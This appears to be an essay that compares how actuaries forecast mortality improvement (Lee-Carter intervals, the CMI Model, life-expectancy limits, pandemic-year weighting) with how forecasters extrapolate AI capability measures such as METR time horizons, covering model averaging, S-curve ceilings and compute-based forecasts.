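A model with two age groups might give each group's forecast error a standard deviation of 1 and assume that the two errors always move together, so their average also has a standard deviation of 1. If each error actually has a standard deviation of 1.2 and the two are independent, their average has a standard deviation of 1.2/√2, or about 0.85.

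| | Each age group | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation in the model | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Actual standard deviation | 1.2 | 0.85 |
| Coverage of the 90% interval | 83% | 95% |
| Coverage after widening all intervals by 20% | 90% | 98% |

Widening every interval by 20% corrects the intervals for the age groups but makes the interval for the average worse. To fix both, the forecaster has to change how errors at different ages relate to each other.

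Changing the model can cause new problems, though. The Social Security working paper also tested a model that projects each age's rate of improvement separately and takes the links between ages from their past errors. For Norwegians aged 65 and over, its intervals were ten times as wide as Lee-Carter's, and coverage rose from 24% to nearly 100%. For life expectancy in Austria, its intervals were about half as wide as Lee-Carter's, and coverage fell from 72% to 25%.

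Combined AI capability scales have the same algebraic form as Lee-Carter, so they may also have the same fault. An interval for the capability number could be about right, or too wide, while intervals for scores on single benchmarks are too narrow. This is an inference from the algebra, and testing it would require years of scores on the same set of benchmarks.

### Four curves through METR's results

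Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows how much the choice of model matters for time horizons. Moss kept the Bayesian treatment of task difficulty the same and changed only the curve that AI ability follows over time, trying four shapes. A straight line means the time horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate, while a quadratic means its growth keeps accelerating. A power law can bend either way, but it bent upwards when fitted to METR's results. The fourth curve levels off.

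Moss compared the four curves by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities each one gave to results left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, and the curves predicted actual success rates about equally well, but their forecasts differed much more. The table gives the mean date for reaching each 50% time horizon, with the 95% interval in brackets. Moss included the 125-year horizon because some forecasters associate it with AI that can automate coding.

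| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The straight line and the quadratic give dates ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Leaving out single results is a weak test of such curves, because an AI model's other results stay in the fit and already show roughly how capable it is. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. The data hardly changed the range of dates Moss had assumed beforehand, so they contained almost no information about when that would happen.

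A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 should help separate the curves, and expected a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the whole period best. When Moss added the older models, the largest difference between scores shrank to about three points. The longer record also bent around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and no single smooth curve fit that bend well.

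Other replies concerned how capable AI models already were. Moss had argued that METR's 80% time horizons were about ten times too long, because they applied to tasks of average difficulty for their length. METR's researchers answered that they fit their curve to tasks of every difficulty, so their figure should be closer to the horizon for a random task. Moss accepted that the original description was wrong but doubted that METR's figure matched either definition. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes. Moss's was 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty and five minutes for a random one. If METR's researchers are right about what their figure means, two reasonable statistical models of similar data give horizons for an existing AI that differ by a factor of eight.

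### Combining the curves

The mixture formula gives the variance added by the difference between the straight-line and quadratic forecasts. For the 125-year horizon, their intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.6 and 0.94 years, and their means are 2.6 years apart. With equal weights, the average variance within the forecasts is 0.61 and the gap between their means adds 1.67, so the total variance is 2.28 and the standard deviation is 1.5 years. The gap accounts for nearly three-quarters of the variance, compared with a little over a third in the annuity example.

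The mean of this mixture, March 2031, is a poor central forecast because it falls in a less probable period between two peaks, one around the end of 2029 and the other in 2032. It is earlier than the whole 95% interval for the straight line and more than a year later than the quadratic's mean. Taking 1.96 standard deviations either side of the mean gives a range from April 2028 to March 2034, which is too wide. Drawing half the simulated futures from each curve and taking the middle 95% gives a range from about October 2028 to August 2033.

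Moss gives the example of someone who is sure that growth is faster than exponential and gives equal weight to the quadratic and the power law. The two models' mean dates are only six months apart, so the difference between them accounts for about 6% of the combined variance. Averaging them therefore hardly allows for the forecaster being wrong about acceleration.

The curve that levels off almost never reaches the time horizon in question, so an average arrival date for that curve isn't meaningful. A forecaster who wants to include it can instead average the forecasts of the time horizon on a fixed date, such as the end of 2030. How much weight to give the curve depends on the arguments for a plateau.

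### Who sets the weights

When one model has clearly predicted better than the others, the forecaster can use the data to set the weights. In Bayesian model averaging, a model's weight is proportional to the forecaster's prior belief in it multiplied by the probability it gave to the data. This can produce extreme weights from weak evidence. Moss's scores measure something slightly different, but if a forecaster converted them into weights in the same way, a gap of six points would mean odds of about 400 to 1. The worst-scoring curve would then get almost no weight, even though the scores are estimates from a limited set of tasks.

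Shang and Haberman use a more cautious rule for mortality, dropping the models that forecast significantly worse than the others in a backtest and weighting the rest equally. The rule helps less when several models do almost equally well, as in Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves.

The results of equal weighting also depend on which curves the forecaster chooses to include. Two of Moss's four curves accelerate, so equal weights would give acceleration a probability of one half. Replacing one of those two with a second curve that levels off would reduce the probability to a quarter. Moss explains including the levelling-off curve with "well, why not?" and calls the choice of the quadratic somewhat arbitrary.

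The weights given to the two models can largely determine the answer. If the forecaster treats both distributions of dates as normal, the chance of reaching a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is about 87% under the quadratic and below 1% under the straight line.

| Weight on the quadratic | Chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 18% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 80% | 70% |

Richards and Currie faced the same difficulty with mortality and concluded that an actuary can quantify uncertainty within a model but not uncertainty about the model itself. The Pensions Regulator gave British pension schemes some guidance in 2008, when it announced that it would examine schemes more closely if they assumed less improvement than the "long cohort" projection. Regulators cannot know which model is right either, but they can decide who should bear the cost if the chosen model is wrong.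 Pensioners have more to lose from a reserve that is too small than from one that is too large.

AI forecasters have no regulator to set a cautious minimum, and their readers worry about different errors. Someone preparing safety measures may fear a late warning, while an investor in data centres may fear that growth will stop. A forecaster can serve both by publishing each curve's forecast and weight, so that readers can apply their own weights.

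### Too few old forecasts

Coverage tests could eventually show which AI forecasters have chosen good weights, but almost no long-range AI forecasts are old enough to test. Kwa and colleagues published theirs in March 2025 for an event they expected between 2028 and 2031. The earliest of Moss's intervals begins in March 2027.

One early comparison suggests that the straight-line interval may have been too narrow. METR's November 2026 doubling time of about 3.6 months is just below Moss's range of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Growth may have been accelerating, as the other curves allow. But Moss's range also leaves out the uncertainty in human task times, and METR had changed its tasks by November.

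Even ten outcomes would be a weak test. If a forecaster's 90% intervals really covered only 70% of outcomes, eight or more of ten independent outcomes would still fall inside them 38% of the time. Ten AI outcomes would be a weaker test, because they are far from independent. The Social Security test checked thousands of death rates, but they all came from the same two decades or so, and mostly from countries where old-age mortality fell faster than Lee-Carter predicted.

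A forecaster also has to decide in advance whether an interval applies to each year separately or to the whole path. Chan, Li and Ng (2011), in *Time-Simultaneous Fan Charts*, simulated future death rates for men aged 60 in Australia and New Zealand. They drew 90% intervals for each year and found that fewer than half of the simulated paths stayed within them for the whole forecast. Even if each year's interval is correct, a path has many chances to fall outside one.

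Chan and colleagues widened all the yearly intervals together until 90% of the paths stayed inside for their whole length. They got similar results by drawing the narrowest band around the 90% of paths closest to the average path. Both methods assume that the model is right, and Chan and colleagues consider model uncertainty much harder to measure than uncertainty about a model's parameters. An AI forecaster who publishes separate 90% intervals for 2027 to 2035 has a fair chance of missing at least one year, so a single miss doesn't prove that the intervals were too narrow.

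Backtests over short periods are possible now, but intervals with good coverage at short range may not have it at longer range. The Social Security paper also forecast the ratio of people surviving past 65 to those aged 20 to 64, which matters directly to state pensions. In England and Wales, Lee-Carter's 90% intervals contained 92% of the outcomes one to five years ahead, 77% at six to ten years, 34% at 11 to 15 years and none at 16 years or more.

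## Setting the long-run rate and deciding whether to assume a ceiling

A pension scheme may need forecasts for 60 years or more, far beyond the range at which Lee-Carter's intervals worked. Somebody has to decide how fast death rates will fall once the recent trend stops being a useful guide. British actuaries do this explicitly, by entering a long-run rate into a model. AI forecasters who extend a straight line are also assuming a long-run rate, usually without stating it.

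### Blending the recent trend into a chosen rate

The CMI Model estimates the current rate of improvement at each age from smoothed data, then moves it gradually to a long-term rate that the user chooses. The CMI illustrates its results with 1.5% a year, a figure many actuaries use, but does not recommend it.

Suppose improvement is 0.5% a year now, as in the late 2010s, and rises in a straight line to a long-term rate of 1.5% after 20 years. The straight line and the 20 years are simplifications. Improvement in year t is 0.5% + 0.05% × t until it reaches 1.5%, and each year's death rate is the previous year's multiplied by (1 − improvement). The table gives the total fall in the death rate.

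| Annual improvement | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% throughout | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.2% |
| 0.5% rising to 1.0% | 6.2% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| 0.5% rising to 1.5% | 7.5% | 18.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5% from the start | 14.0% | 26.1% | 45.4% |

Assuming a long-run improvement rate of 1.5% instead of 1.0% hardly changes the forecast for the first ten years. After 40 years, it makes the forecast death rate 14% lower, and we can't determine from data available today which rate is right.

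Blending toward a shared long-term rate also keeps groups' death rates from diverging indefinitely, as they can under Lee-Carter. Between 2001 and 2020, mortality at ages 65 to 89 improved about 1.5 percentage points a year faster in the less deprived areas of England and Wales than in the more deprived ones. Pension scheme members tend to come from the less deprived areas, so the CMI encourages actuaries to consider adjusting the starting rate. But if the gap lasted 46 years, it would halve the death rate in the less deprived areas relative to the more deprived ones.

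### Limits that people outlived

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, argued that forecasters should take their long-run rate from the long-run record. For each year since 1840, they found the country where women had the highest life expectancy. This maximum rose from a little over 45 years, in Sweden, to almost 85, in Japan. A straight line rising 0.243 years, or about three months, per calendar year accounted for 99% of the variation.

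They compared this record with the maximum life expectancies that experts had proposed. In 1928, when American life expectancy was about 57, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach given the knowledge of the time, and calculated a limit of 64.75 years. He had no data for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect more than 35 further years without a breakthrough against ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. On average, life expectancy passed the limits proposed between 1928 and 1990 five years after their publication. It had not yet passed some later limits in 2002.

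If the straight line continued, record life expectancy would reach 100 in about six decades. Official forecasters expected much less. Japan's forecasters projected a life expectancy of 82.95 years for both sexes combined in 2050, while extending the fall in Japanese death rates since 1950 gave 90.91.

Other demographers doubted that the line was straight. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* re-examines the data and concludes that life expectancy rose more slowly when the gains came mainly from reducing cardiovascular disease than it had during the fight against infections.

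### Evidence of slower gains

Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in 2024 with data for 1990 to 2019 from the United States and eight of the world's longest-lived populations. UIC's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing* reports that life expectancy in the longest-lived populations rose by an average of 6.5 years. ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says* reports that the pace fell from about 2.5 years per decade in 1990 to 1.5 in the 2010s. Preventing every death before age 50 would have added at most another 1.5 years. Olshansky calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall", because treatments that slow ageing might still break it.

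Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, studied birth cohorts in 23 rich countries. Among people born between 1900 and 1938, the highest national cohort life expectancy rose by 0.46 years per birth year. Extending that trend gives a life expectancy of 100 for people born in 1980. They then used six methods to forecast the remaining mortality of people born between 1939 and 2000. In these forecasts, the gain fell to between 0.22 and 0.29 years per birth year, and no cohort reached a life expectancy of 100.

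Mortality forecasts have often been too pessimistic, so five of the methods were tested on people born between 1919 and 1938. Lee-Carter underestimated their life expectancy by 2.37 years on average. That is 79% of the gap between its newer forecasts and the straight line, so the same bias could explain most of the slowdown it predicts. For the method with the smallest error, the error was only 13% of the corresponding gap.

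The Swiss slowdown also reflects smaller gains at young ages, with those under age 5 accounting for 54% of it and those under age 20 for 70%. These figures involve no forecasts, because everyone in the study had already reached 20. Preventing child deaths adds less to life expectancy as those deaths become rarer. Suppose 10% of children die before age five and each loses about 65 years of life. Preventing all these deaths adds 6.5 years to life expectancy. If only 0.4% die and each loses 80 years, preventing them adds about four months. When Andrade and colleagues doubled the future pace of improvement at every age, the Swiss gain rose from 0.20 to 0.32 years per birth year, still well below the old pace.

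If people were nearing a common biological limit, gains in life expectancy should slow first in the longest-lived populations. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) looked for this pattern in 450 regions of Western Europe. The table gives the average yearly gain in life expectancy, in days.

| Regions | Men, 1992–99 | Men, 2010–19 | Women, 1992–99 | Women, 2010–19 |
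|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest life expectancy | 64 | 96 | 56 | 48 |
| Top tenth | 90 | 77 | 60 | 44 |
| Average | 101 | 65 | 72 | 40 |
| Bottom tenth | 129 | 59 | 94 | 39 |

Improvement slowed most in the regions with the lowest life expectancy, which is evidence against a ceiling just above today's leaders. But it does not support Oeppen and Vaupel's 2002 straight line, which rises by 89 days a year for women. The record across all the regions rose by only 49 days a year between 1992 and 2019.

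An actuary can translate both positions into a long-term rate. If death rates rise by 10% with each year of age and fall by 1.5% each calendar year at every age, each death rate moves to an age about 0.16 years higher every year, and life expectancy rises by roughly the same amount. Matching Oeppen and Vaupel's slope would require death rates to fall by about 2.3% a year, and matching the 2010s slope of 1.5 years per decade would require about 1.4%. These estimates are rough because much of the historical gain came from lower child mortality. Neither slope supports a long-term rate of zero, and the estimates suggest that the practical dispute is about a rate between 1.4% and 2.3%, with the usual British choice near the bottom of that range.

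### Adding up causes of death

A forecaster can also produce a slowdown simply by splitting the data. Suppose two causes of death each account for half of mortality, and death rates fall by 3% a year for one and 1% for the other. The total is falling by 2% a year at the start. Extending that total for 50 years leaves 0.98^50, or 36.4% of the original mortality. Extending each cause separately leaves

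0.5 × 0.97^50 + 0.5 × 0.99^50 = 41.2%,

which is about 13% higher. By then the slowly improving cause accounts for 74% of deaths, so the total is improving by only 1.5% a year.

In 1995 the demographer John Wilmoth showed that, for certain models including Lee-Carter, forecasting each cause of death separately gives higher total mortality than forecasting all causes together, as *Modelling cause of death mortality and the impact of cause elimination* recounts. The higher forecast isn't necessarily more accurate, because it assumes that mortality from each cause keeps changing at its own pace for decades, whereas medicine has sometimes started to make progress against diseases that had long resisted treatment. According to Wilmoth, an expert panel that reviewed the US Social Security projections in 2003 recommended projecting all causes together and assuming faster improvement.

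Smoking is an exception. *Trends in causes of death in low-mortality countries (2014)* concludes that allowing for smoking's distorting effects can improve mortality projections. Smoking often kills people decades after they start, so forecasters can use past smoking to help predict future deaths.

Projecting each part separately also gives a higher total for quantities that grow, but here a higher total means a faster forecast. Suppose half of all computing power belongs to companies that double theirs every year and half to companies that multiply theirs by six every year. The total grows fourfold in the first year. Extending that fourfold rate gives 1,024-fold growth after five years, while projecting the two halves separately gives 3,904-fold. By then the faster group holds over 99% of the total, so the forecast depends almost entirely on whether that group's growth can last.

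An AI forecaster therefore needs to know whether a quantity is a sum of growing parts, like compute and revenue, or a sum of falling parts, like loss and mortality. The floor E in the scaling law for loss acts like a cause of death whose rate never falls, although this parallel between loss and mortality is an inference from the formulas. In the original Chinchilla fit, E made up 87% of the predicted loss of a model with 70 billion parameters, so extending the recent percentage fall in total loss would be too optimistic.

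### A plateau in time horizons

The AI version of the lifespan dispute began in February 2026. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons for 15 record-setting models, the newest from November 2025. Growth along such a curve speeds up until an inflection point and then slows. In the symmetrical form they used, the inflection point is halfway to the ceiling, and they estimated that it fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

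This comparison gives the S-curve an advantage because it has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues also fitted it by minimising squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm. A 10% error on a horizon of 150 minutes adds 225 to the sum of squares, while a tenfold error on GPT-2's two seconds adds about 0.1. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the newest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and that they tested the curves on the data used to fit them. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to exponential growth and don't claim to have refuted it.

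They also propose a mechanism in a second model, where the time horizon is the product of two abilities, one from the base model and one from reasoning training, and each follows its own S-curve. When one technology matures, another can keep growth going, so a series of S-curves can look exponential until the breakthroughs stop. In their fit, base ability passed its inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would do so in June 2026.

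Later measurements were higher than both versions predicted. If the single curve was near o3's 110 minutes at its inflection, its ceiling was under four hours. METR had already measured about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, and measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 the same month. The two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and fell below it afterwards. Extending the seven-month doubling time from o3 gives about 12 hours by mid-November, when METR's estimate for the best models was about a working week.

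In his reply, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential trend ends but argues that forecasters tend to place the end at the time they are writing. United Nations demographers repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off, and energy forecasters did the same with solar installations. For a process that nobody understands, Alexander suggests defaulting to Lindy's law, under which a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more. Counting from 2019, AI's trend has lasted seven years, so the law gives it an even chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two.

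Forecasts from Lindy's law depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the acceleration of 2024, about two and a half years ago, the chance of an end within two years is 44%. Alexander's examples are mostly selected failures, though they include the airspeed record, which did stop at about 3,500 km/h. In 2002, Lindy's law would have given Oeppen and Vaupel's 160-year trend only an 11% chance of ending within 20 years, yet gains in the longest-lived countries slowed within that time. One case does not refute an 11% forecast, but it shows that a long record gives only limited assurance that a trend will continue.

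### Why early data cannot locate the ceiling

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why S-curve forecasts fail so often. The most common S-curve, the logistic, follows

growth per year = k × y × (1 − y/L),

where y is the current level, k the initial growth rate and L the ceiling. While y is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exactly exponential. Early data therefore contain plenty of information about k and hardly any about L.

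Suppose a time horizon starts at one hour and its ceiling is either 1,000 or 10,000 hours. After enough time for six doublings under pure exponential growth, the horizon reaches 60 hours with the lower ceiling and 64 with the higher. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was far wider than this gap, so we could not tell the two ceilings apart using measurements of that quality. After enough time for nine doublings, the values are 339 and 487 hours, and the difference might be visible.

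Real growth may not follow a logistic curve, which makes the problem worse. In one of Sandberg and colleagues' examples, growth is exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point could not be used to locate the ceiling. A new product's spread among enthusiasts might also give no information about how everyone else will respond.

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated the best case, in which the curve really is logistic. They estimated the ceiling from five noisy points before the inflection and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the estimates averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. Even these results may overstate the method's accuracy, because they assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

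Fitted S-curves tend to level off too early and too low, usually with the inflection close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. *Forecasting (2020)*, a review of forecasting methods, similarly warns that a fitted S-curve will flatten "as early and as low" as the procedure allows. A July 2020 forecast of this kind predicted 14 million coronavirus infections worldwide, and by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many. This bias would produce an inflection point like Ge and colleagues', which falls less than six months before their newest model. Moss's levelling-off curve has the same problem.

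Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think growth meets strong resistance early. An independently known ceiling is much more useful. A benchmark score, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so S-curves suit single benchmarks better than time horizons, which have no known maximum.

### Forecasts built from inputs

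Forecasters can avoid fitting a ceiling by asking what drives the trend. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, do this with computing power. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Developers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and further improvements may become harder to find. After a short adjustment, this gives

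growth in horizon = e × (1 + r) × growth in compute,

with growth measured in logarithms. Here e is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute, and r is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues put e at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r. The product is 0.89, so horizons should grow nearly as fast as compute, as they did at OpenAI. If the growth rate of compute halves, the horizon's doubling time doubles.

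They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success it arrives seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower pace. If growth halves in three years, a milestone two years away is unaffected, while one six years away arrives three years late.

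A test of the model compared small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two AI model families whose training methods changed little with size. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation in horizons within each family and benchmark, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The line flattened slightly at the top. Extending that curvature increased the delay for a one-week horizon from two years to seven, so a slight bend in limited data can change the forecast greatly.

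Time horizons have since grown faster than the model can easily account for. In the model, a fall in the doubling time from seven months to 3.6 would require compute growth to rise from, say, fourfold a year to about 15-fold, but growth in chip sales has slowed. The model does not allow for AI doing more of the research itself, which is METR's main explanation for Anthropic's acceleration. At the present pace, a one-month horizon is about two doublings away and would arrive in mid-2027. Slower compute growth could still delay later milestones, though perhaps by less than the model implies.

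In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) uses inputs to forecast abilities that have no trend yet. A 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics, so nobody could have used it to extrapolate progress in either. Erdil starts from the human brain, which shows that about 10^24 FLOP of learning is enough for human-level ability, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm should take no more than 10^45 FLOP, an upper limit on the compute used in evolution's search. Erdil treats every order of magnitude between the compute used so far and that limit as equally likely to be enough. A thousandfold increase by 2030 then gives around a 20% chance of having enough, which Erdil halves to allow for errors in the model. Flexible use of that compute should raise the chance again, by an unknown amount.

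Dublin's 1928 limit also came from inputs, the lowest death rates thought possible at each age. It failed because the knowledge of 1928 was a poor guide to what medicine could achieve. Erdil's use of the brain is safer in one respect, because it shows that a level of ability is possible without treating that level as a maximum. But the probability still depends on an arbitrary spread over many orders of magnitude.

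Inputs are probably most useful for forecasting the next few years, when they are already partly fixed. Data centres under construction limit the compute available two years from now, much as past smoking affects future deaths. For later years, an AI forecaster could borrow the CMI's blend. For example, the doubling time could start at 3.6 months, with the number of doublings per year moving in a straight line to a long-run rate over five years. The long-run doubling time could be 10.6 months, which Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives if horizons would otherwise double every seven months and compute growth drops from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year.

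| Long-run assumption | Growth after two years | Growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 100-fold | 100,000-fold |
| Doubling every 7 months | 65-fold | 6,300-fold |
| Doubling every 10.6 months | 55-fold | 2,300-fold |
| No further growth | 40-fold | 320-fold |

A mortality forecaster can use a century or more of data to choose the long-run rate, but an AI forecaster has only seven years of time horizons. The two-year forecasts in the table differ by a factor of 2.5, which is tolerable given measurement error. The five-year forecasts differ by a factor of more than 300, almost entirely because of a number the forecaster has to choose, and the table does not even include further acceleration.

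## Revising a forecast when new data surprise

When new data differ from a forecast, the gap may be noise, such as the effect of a mild winter that kept deaths low for one year. It may be a lasting shift in level, which moves all later values by the same proportion. Or it may be the start of a new slope, in which case the gap keeps growing.

Suppose a forecaster expects death rates to fall by 1% a year, and this year they fall by 4%. If the extra fall was noise, the ten-year forecast needs no change. If it was a shift in level, death rates after ten years will be 3% lower than forecast. If they keep falling by 4% a year, they will be 26% lower than forecast. The forecaster cannot tell from one observation which case is right, but still has to decide how much to revise the forecast.

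### How much of a surprise to keep

A state-space model separates a true value, which nobody sees directly, from noisy measurements of it. In the simplest version, the true value shifts by a random amount each year, on top of any known trend. When a new measurement arrives, the forecaster moves the estimate by a fraction of the surprise, which is the gap between the measurement and the forecast. This fraction, K, is called the gain.

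The best K depends on q, the variance of the true yearly shifts divided by the variance of the noise. Take the noise variance as 1, and let P be the variance of the forecast's error just before the new measurement. Weighting the forecast and the measurement by their precision gives K = P/(P + 1). The error variance after the update is also P/(P + 1), so it equals K. The true value then shifts again, which adds q, and next year's P is K + q. Once the process has settled down, K is the same every year, so

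K = (K + q)/(K + q + 1), which gives K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2.

| q | Share of a surprise kept (K) | Share of a lasting shift recognised after three years | Typical error caused by noise, as a share of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 26% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 61% | 40% |
| 1 | 62% | 94% | 67% |

A high gain makes the forecast respond faster to a real change but also makes it more sensitive to noise. The formula works for a pace as well as a level, if each measurement of the pace has independent noise. A change in pace has larger consequences, though, because it affects the forecast again every year. A model that tracks both needs a separate gain for each.

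The CMI Model handles this trade-off with a smoothing parameter. Smoothing methods of this kind look for a trend that is close to the data but does not change abruptly. A simple one chooses the trend values μ that minimise

Σ(y(t) − μ(t))² + λ × Σ(μ(t) − μ(t−1))²,

where y(t) is the recorded value and λ is the smoothing parameter. In a long series, the latest trend value is the same as the state-space estimate with q = 1/λ. Setting λ to 10 therefore keeps 27% of a surprise, and setting it to 1 keeps 62%. The CMI's version has more parts, so its parameter does not convert directly into a gain. But the cut in smoothing that the CMI made in CMI_2018 had the same kind of effect: the projections respond faster to a new trend, and also to a bad flu season.

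### Weights for the pandemic years

The gain formula keeps the same share of every surprise, however large. This works better for ordinary years than for 2020, when death rates in England and Wales were 14% higher than in 2019 by the CMI's estimate at the time. A forecaster who kept 27% of that jump would have raised every future death rate by almost 4%.

From CMI_2020 onwards, the CMI let users choose how much weight to give each year's data. Its standard version gave 2020 no weight, which treated all of that year's unexpected mortality as noise. The CMI explains that an ordinary update would have cut projected life expectancy by more than most users thought reasonable. CMI_2021 ignored 2021 as well. *Mortality projection models*, a joint British and American comparison, describes a US model that also used no data after 2019.

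The data for 2022 were harder to dismiss because death rates, though still 6% above their 2019 level, had become less volatile. The CMI had been inclined to give 2022 full weight, depending on that year's mortality. It settled on 25% because it thought most users would find the fall in life expectancy too large under full weight. It planned to raise the weight on new data steadily until about 2025, according to Actuarial Post's *Life expectancy assumptions to fall if CMI proposals adopted*.

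In a state-space model, giving a measurement 25% weight means treating its noise variance as four times as large. A forecaster who normally adjusts the estimate by 27% of a surprise would then adjust it by about 8%, and one who normally adjusts it by 62% would adjust it by 29%. Few users would have guessed this from the weight alone. The consultancy Barnett Waddingham, which helped the CMI with its later changes, recalls in *Losing weights* that users were uneasy about how subjective the weights were and struggled to understand them.

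The table shows how cohort life expectancy at 65 changed from each version to the next.

| Version | Treatment of the pandemic years | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMI_2021 | No weight on 2020 or 2021 | 2 weeks lower | 2 weeks lower |
| CMI_2022 | No weight on 2020 or 2021, 25% on 2022 | 7 months lower | 6 months lower |
| CMI_2023 | No weight on 2020 or 2021, 15% on 2022 and 2023 | 5 weeks lower | 2 weeks lower |
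| CMI_2024 | Full weight on every year, with a fading overlay | 3 months higher | 2 weeks higher |
| CMI_2025 | Same method as CMI_2024 | 8 weeks higher | 6 weeks higher |

In the last two versions, men regained about five of the seven months of projected life expectancy they lost in CMI_2022, and women regained about two of their six. This reversal does not clearly show that the 25% weight on 2022 was still too high, because the CMI (2025) attributes the rise at pensioner ages in CMI_2024 mainly to a change in how the model treats different ages.

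### A fading overlay and separate trends by age

CMI_2024 replaced the weights with an explicit model of the pandemic. It splits mortality into an underlying trend and a temporary addition, the overlay, which starts in 2020 and halves every year. Barnett Waddingham put the overlay at about 12% of underlying mortality in 2020, 6% in 2021 and less than 1% by 2024. The underlying trend and the size of the overlay are fitted to all the data, but the half-life is an assumption that users can change. Daneel (2025), in *CMI proposes significant changes to the CMI Model*, expected users to find the half-life more intuitive than weights because it has a real-world meaning.

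LCP's *Continuous Mortality Investigation (“CMI”) Consultation on CMI_2024*, a response from a pensions consultancy, reports that people often asked why assuming more excess deaths should lengthen life expectancy. The model projects the underlying trend, and deaths assigned to the overlay for excess deaths don't count against that trend. A larger or slower-fading overlay therefore leaves lower underlying mortality.

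The half-life therefore matters, and the data do not determine it precisely. The CMI considered nine months nearly as reasonable as a year, although the shorter half-life would have lowered life expectancy at older ages by about 0.5%. LCP pointed out that the case for a year depended heavily on low mortality in 2024. If deaths that year had been closer to their 2016–2018 level, a half-life of six months or less might have fitted better. A one-year half-life would not suit every country either. Barnett Waddingham notes that Dutch actuaries were in effect using about 2.4 years, and that Australia had no large jump in mortality until 2022.

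The other major change was to use separate period terms for different ages. In 2024, mortality at ages 75 to 100 was the lowest on record, but at ages 20 to 44 it was higher than in any year from 2011 to 2019. The old model averaged these trends, and separating them raised life expectancy for older people and lowered it for younger ones. WTW calculated in *CMI consultation may increase longevity assumptions* (2025) that the CMI's original proposal would lower life expectancy by 0.7% for men aged 45 and raise it by 2.3% for men aged 85.

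The number of period terms in the model also affected the results. The proposal had three and raised life expectancy for men aged 65 by about five weeks compared with CMI_2023. The final version, according to the CMI, had five and some smaller changes, and raised it by about three months. The difference of roughly eight weeks is as large as the whole revision in CMI_2025, which came from another year of death data. Much of what looks like a response to new data can therefore come from changes to the model.

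### Rules for routine revisions

The CMI now revises its forecasts in a fairly predictable way. It publishes a new version each year, a few months after the data year ends, and aims to release CMI_2026 in March 2027. It also introduced a review policy with the CMI_2024 proposals. According to Barnett Waddingham, the CMI will consider changing its method if the new year's mortality differs from the previous trend by more than 3.5%, or if cohort life expectancy moves by more than 0.5%. These thresholds are guidelines, so exceeding one leads to a review but not automatically to a change.

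The CMI also publishes what its next forecast would be under different outcomes. Daneel and colleagues give these figures for life expectancy at 65, assuming that CMI_2026 uses the same method as CMI_2025.

| Mortality improvement in 2026 | Change for men | Change for women |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| 0% | +0.2% | +0.1% |
| +1% | +0.6% | +0.4% |
| +2% | +1.0% | +0.8% |
| +4% | +1.9% | +1.6% |

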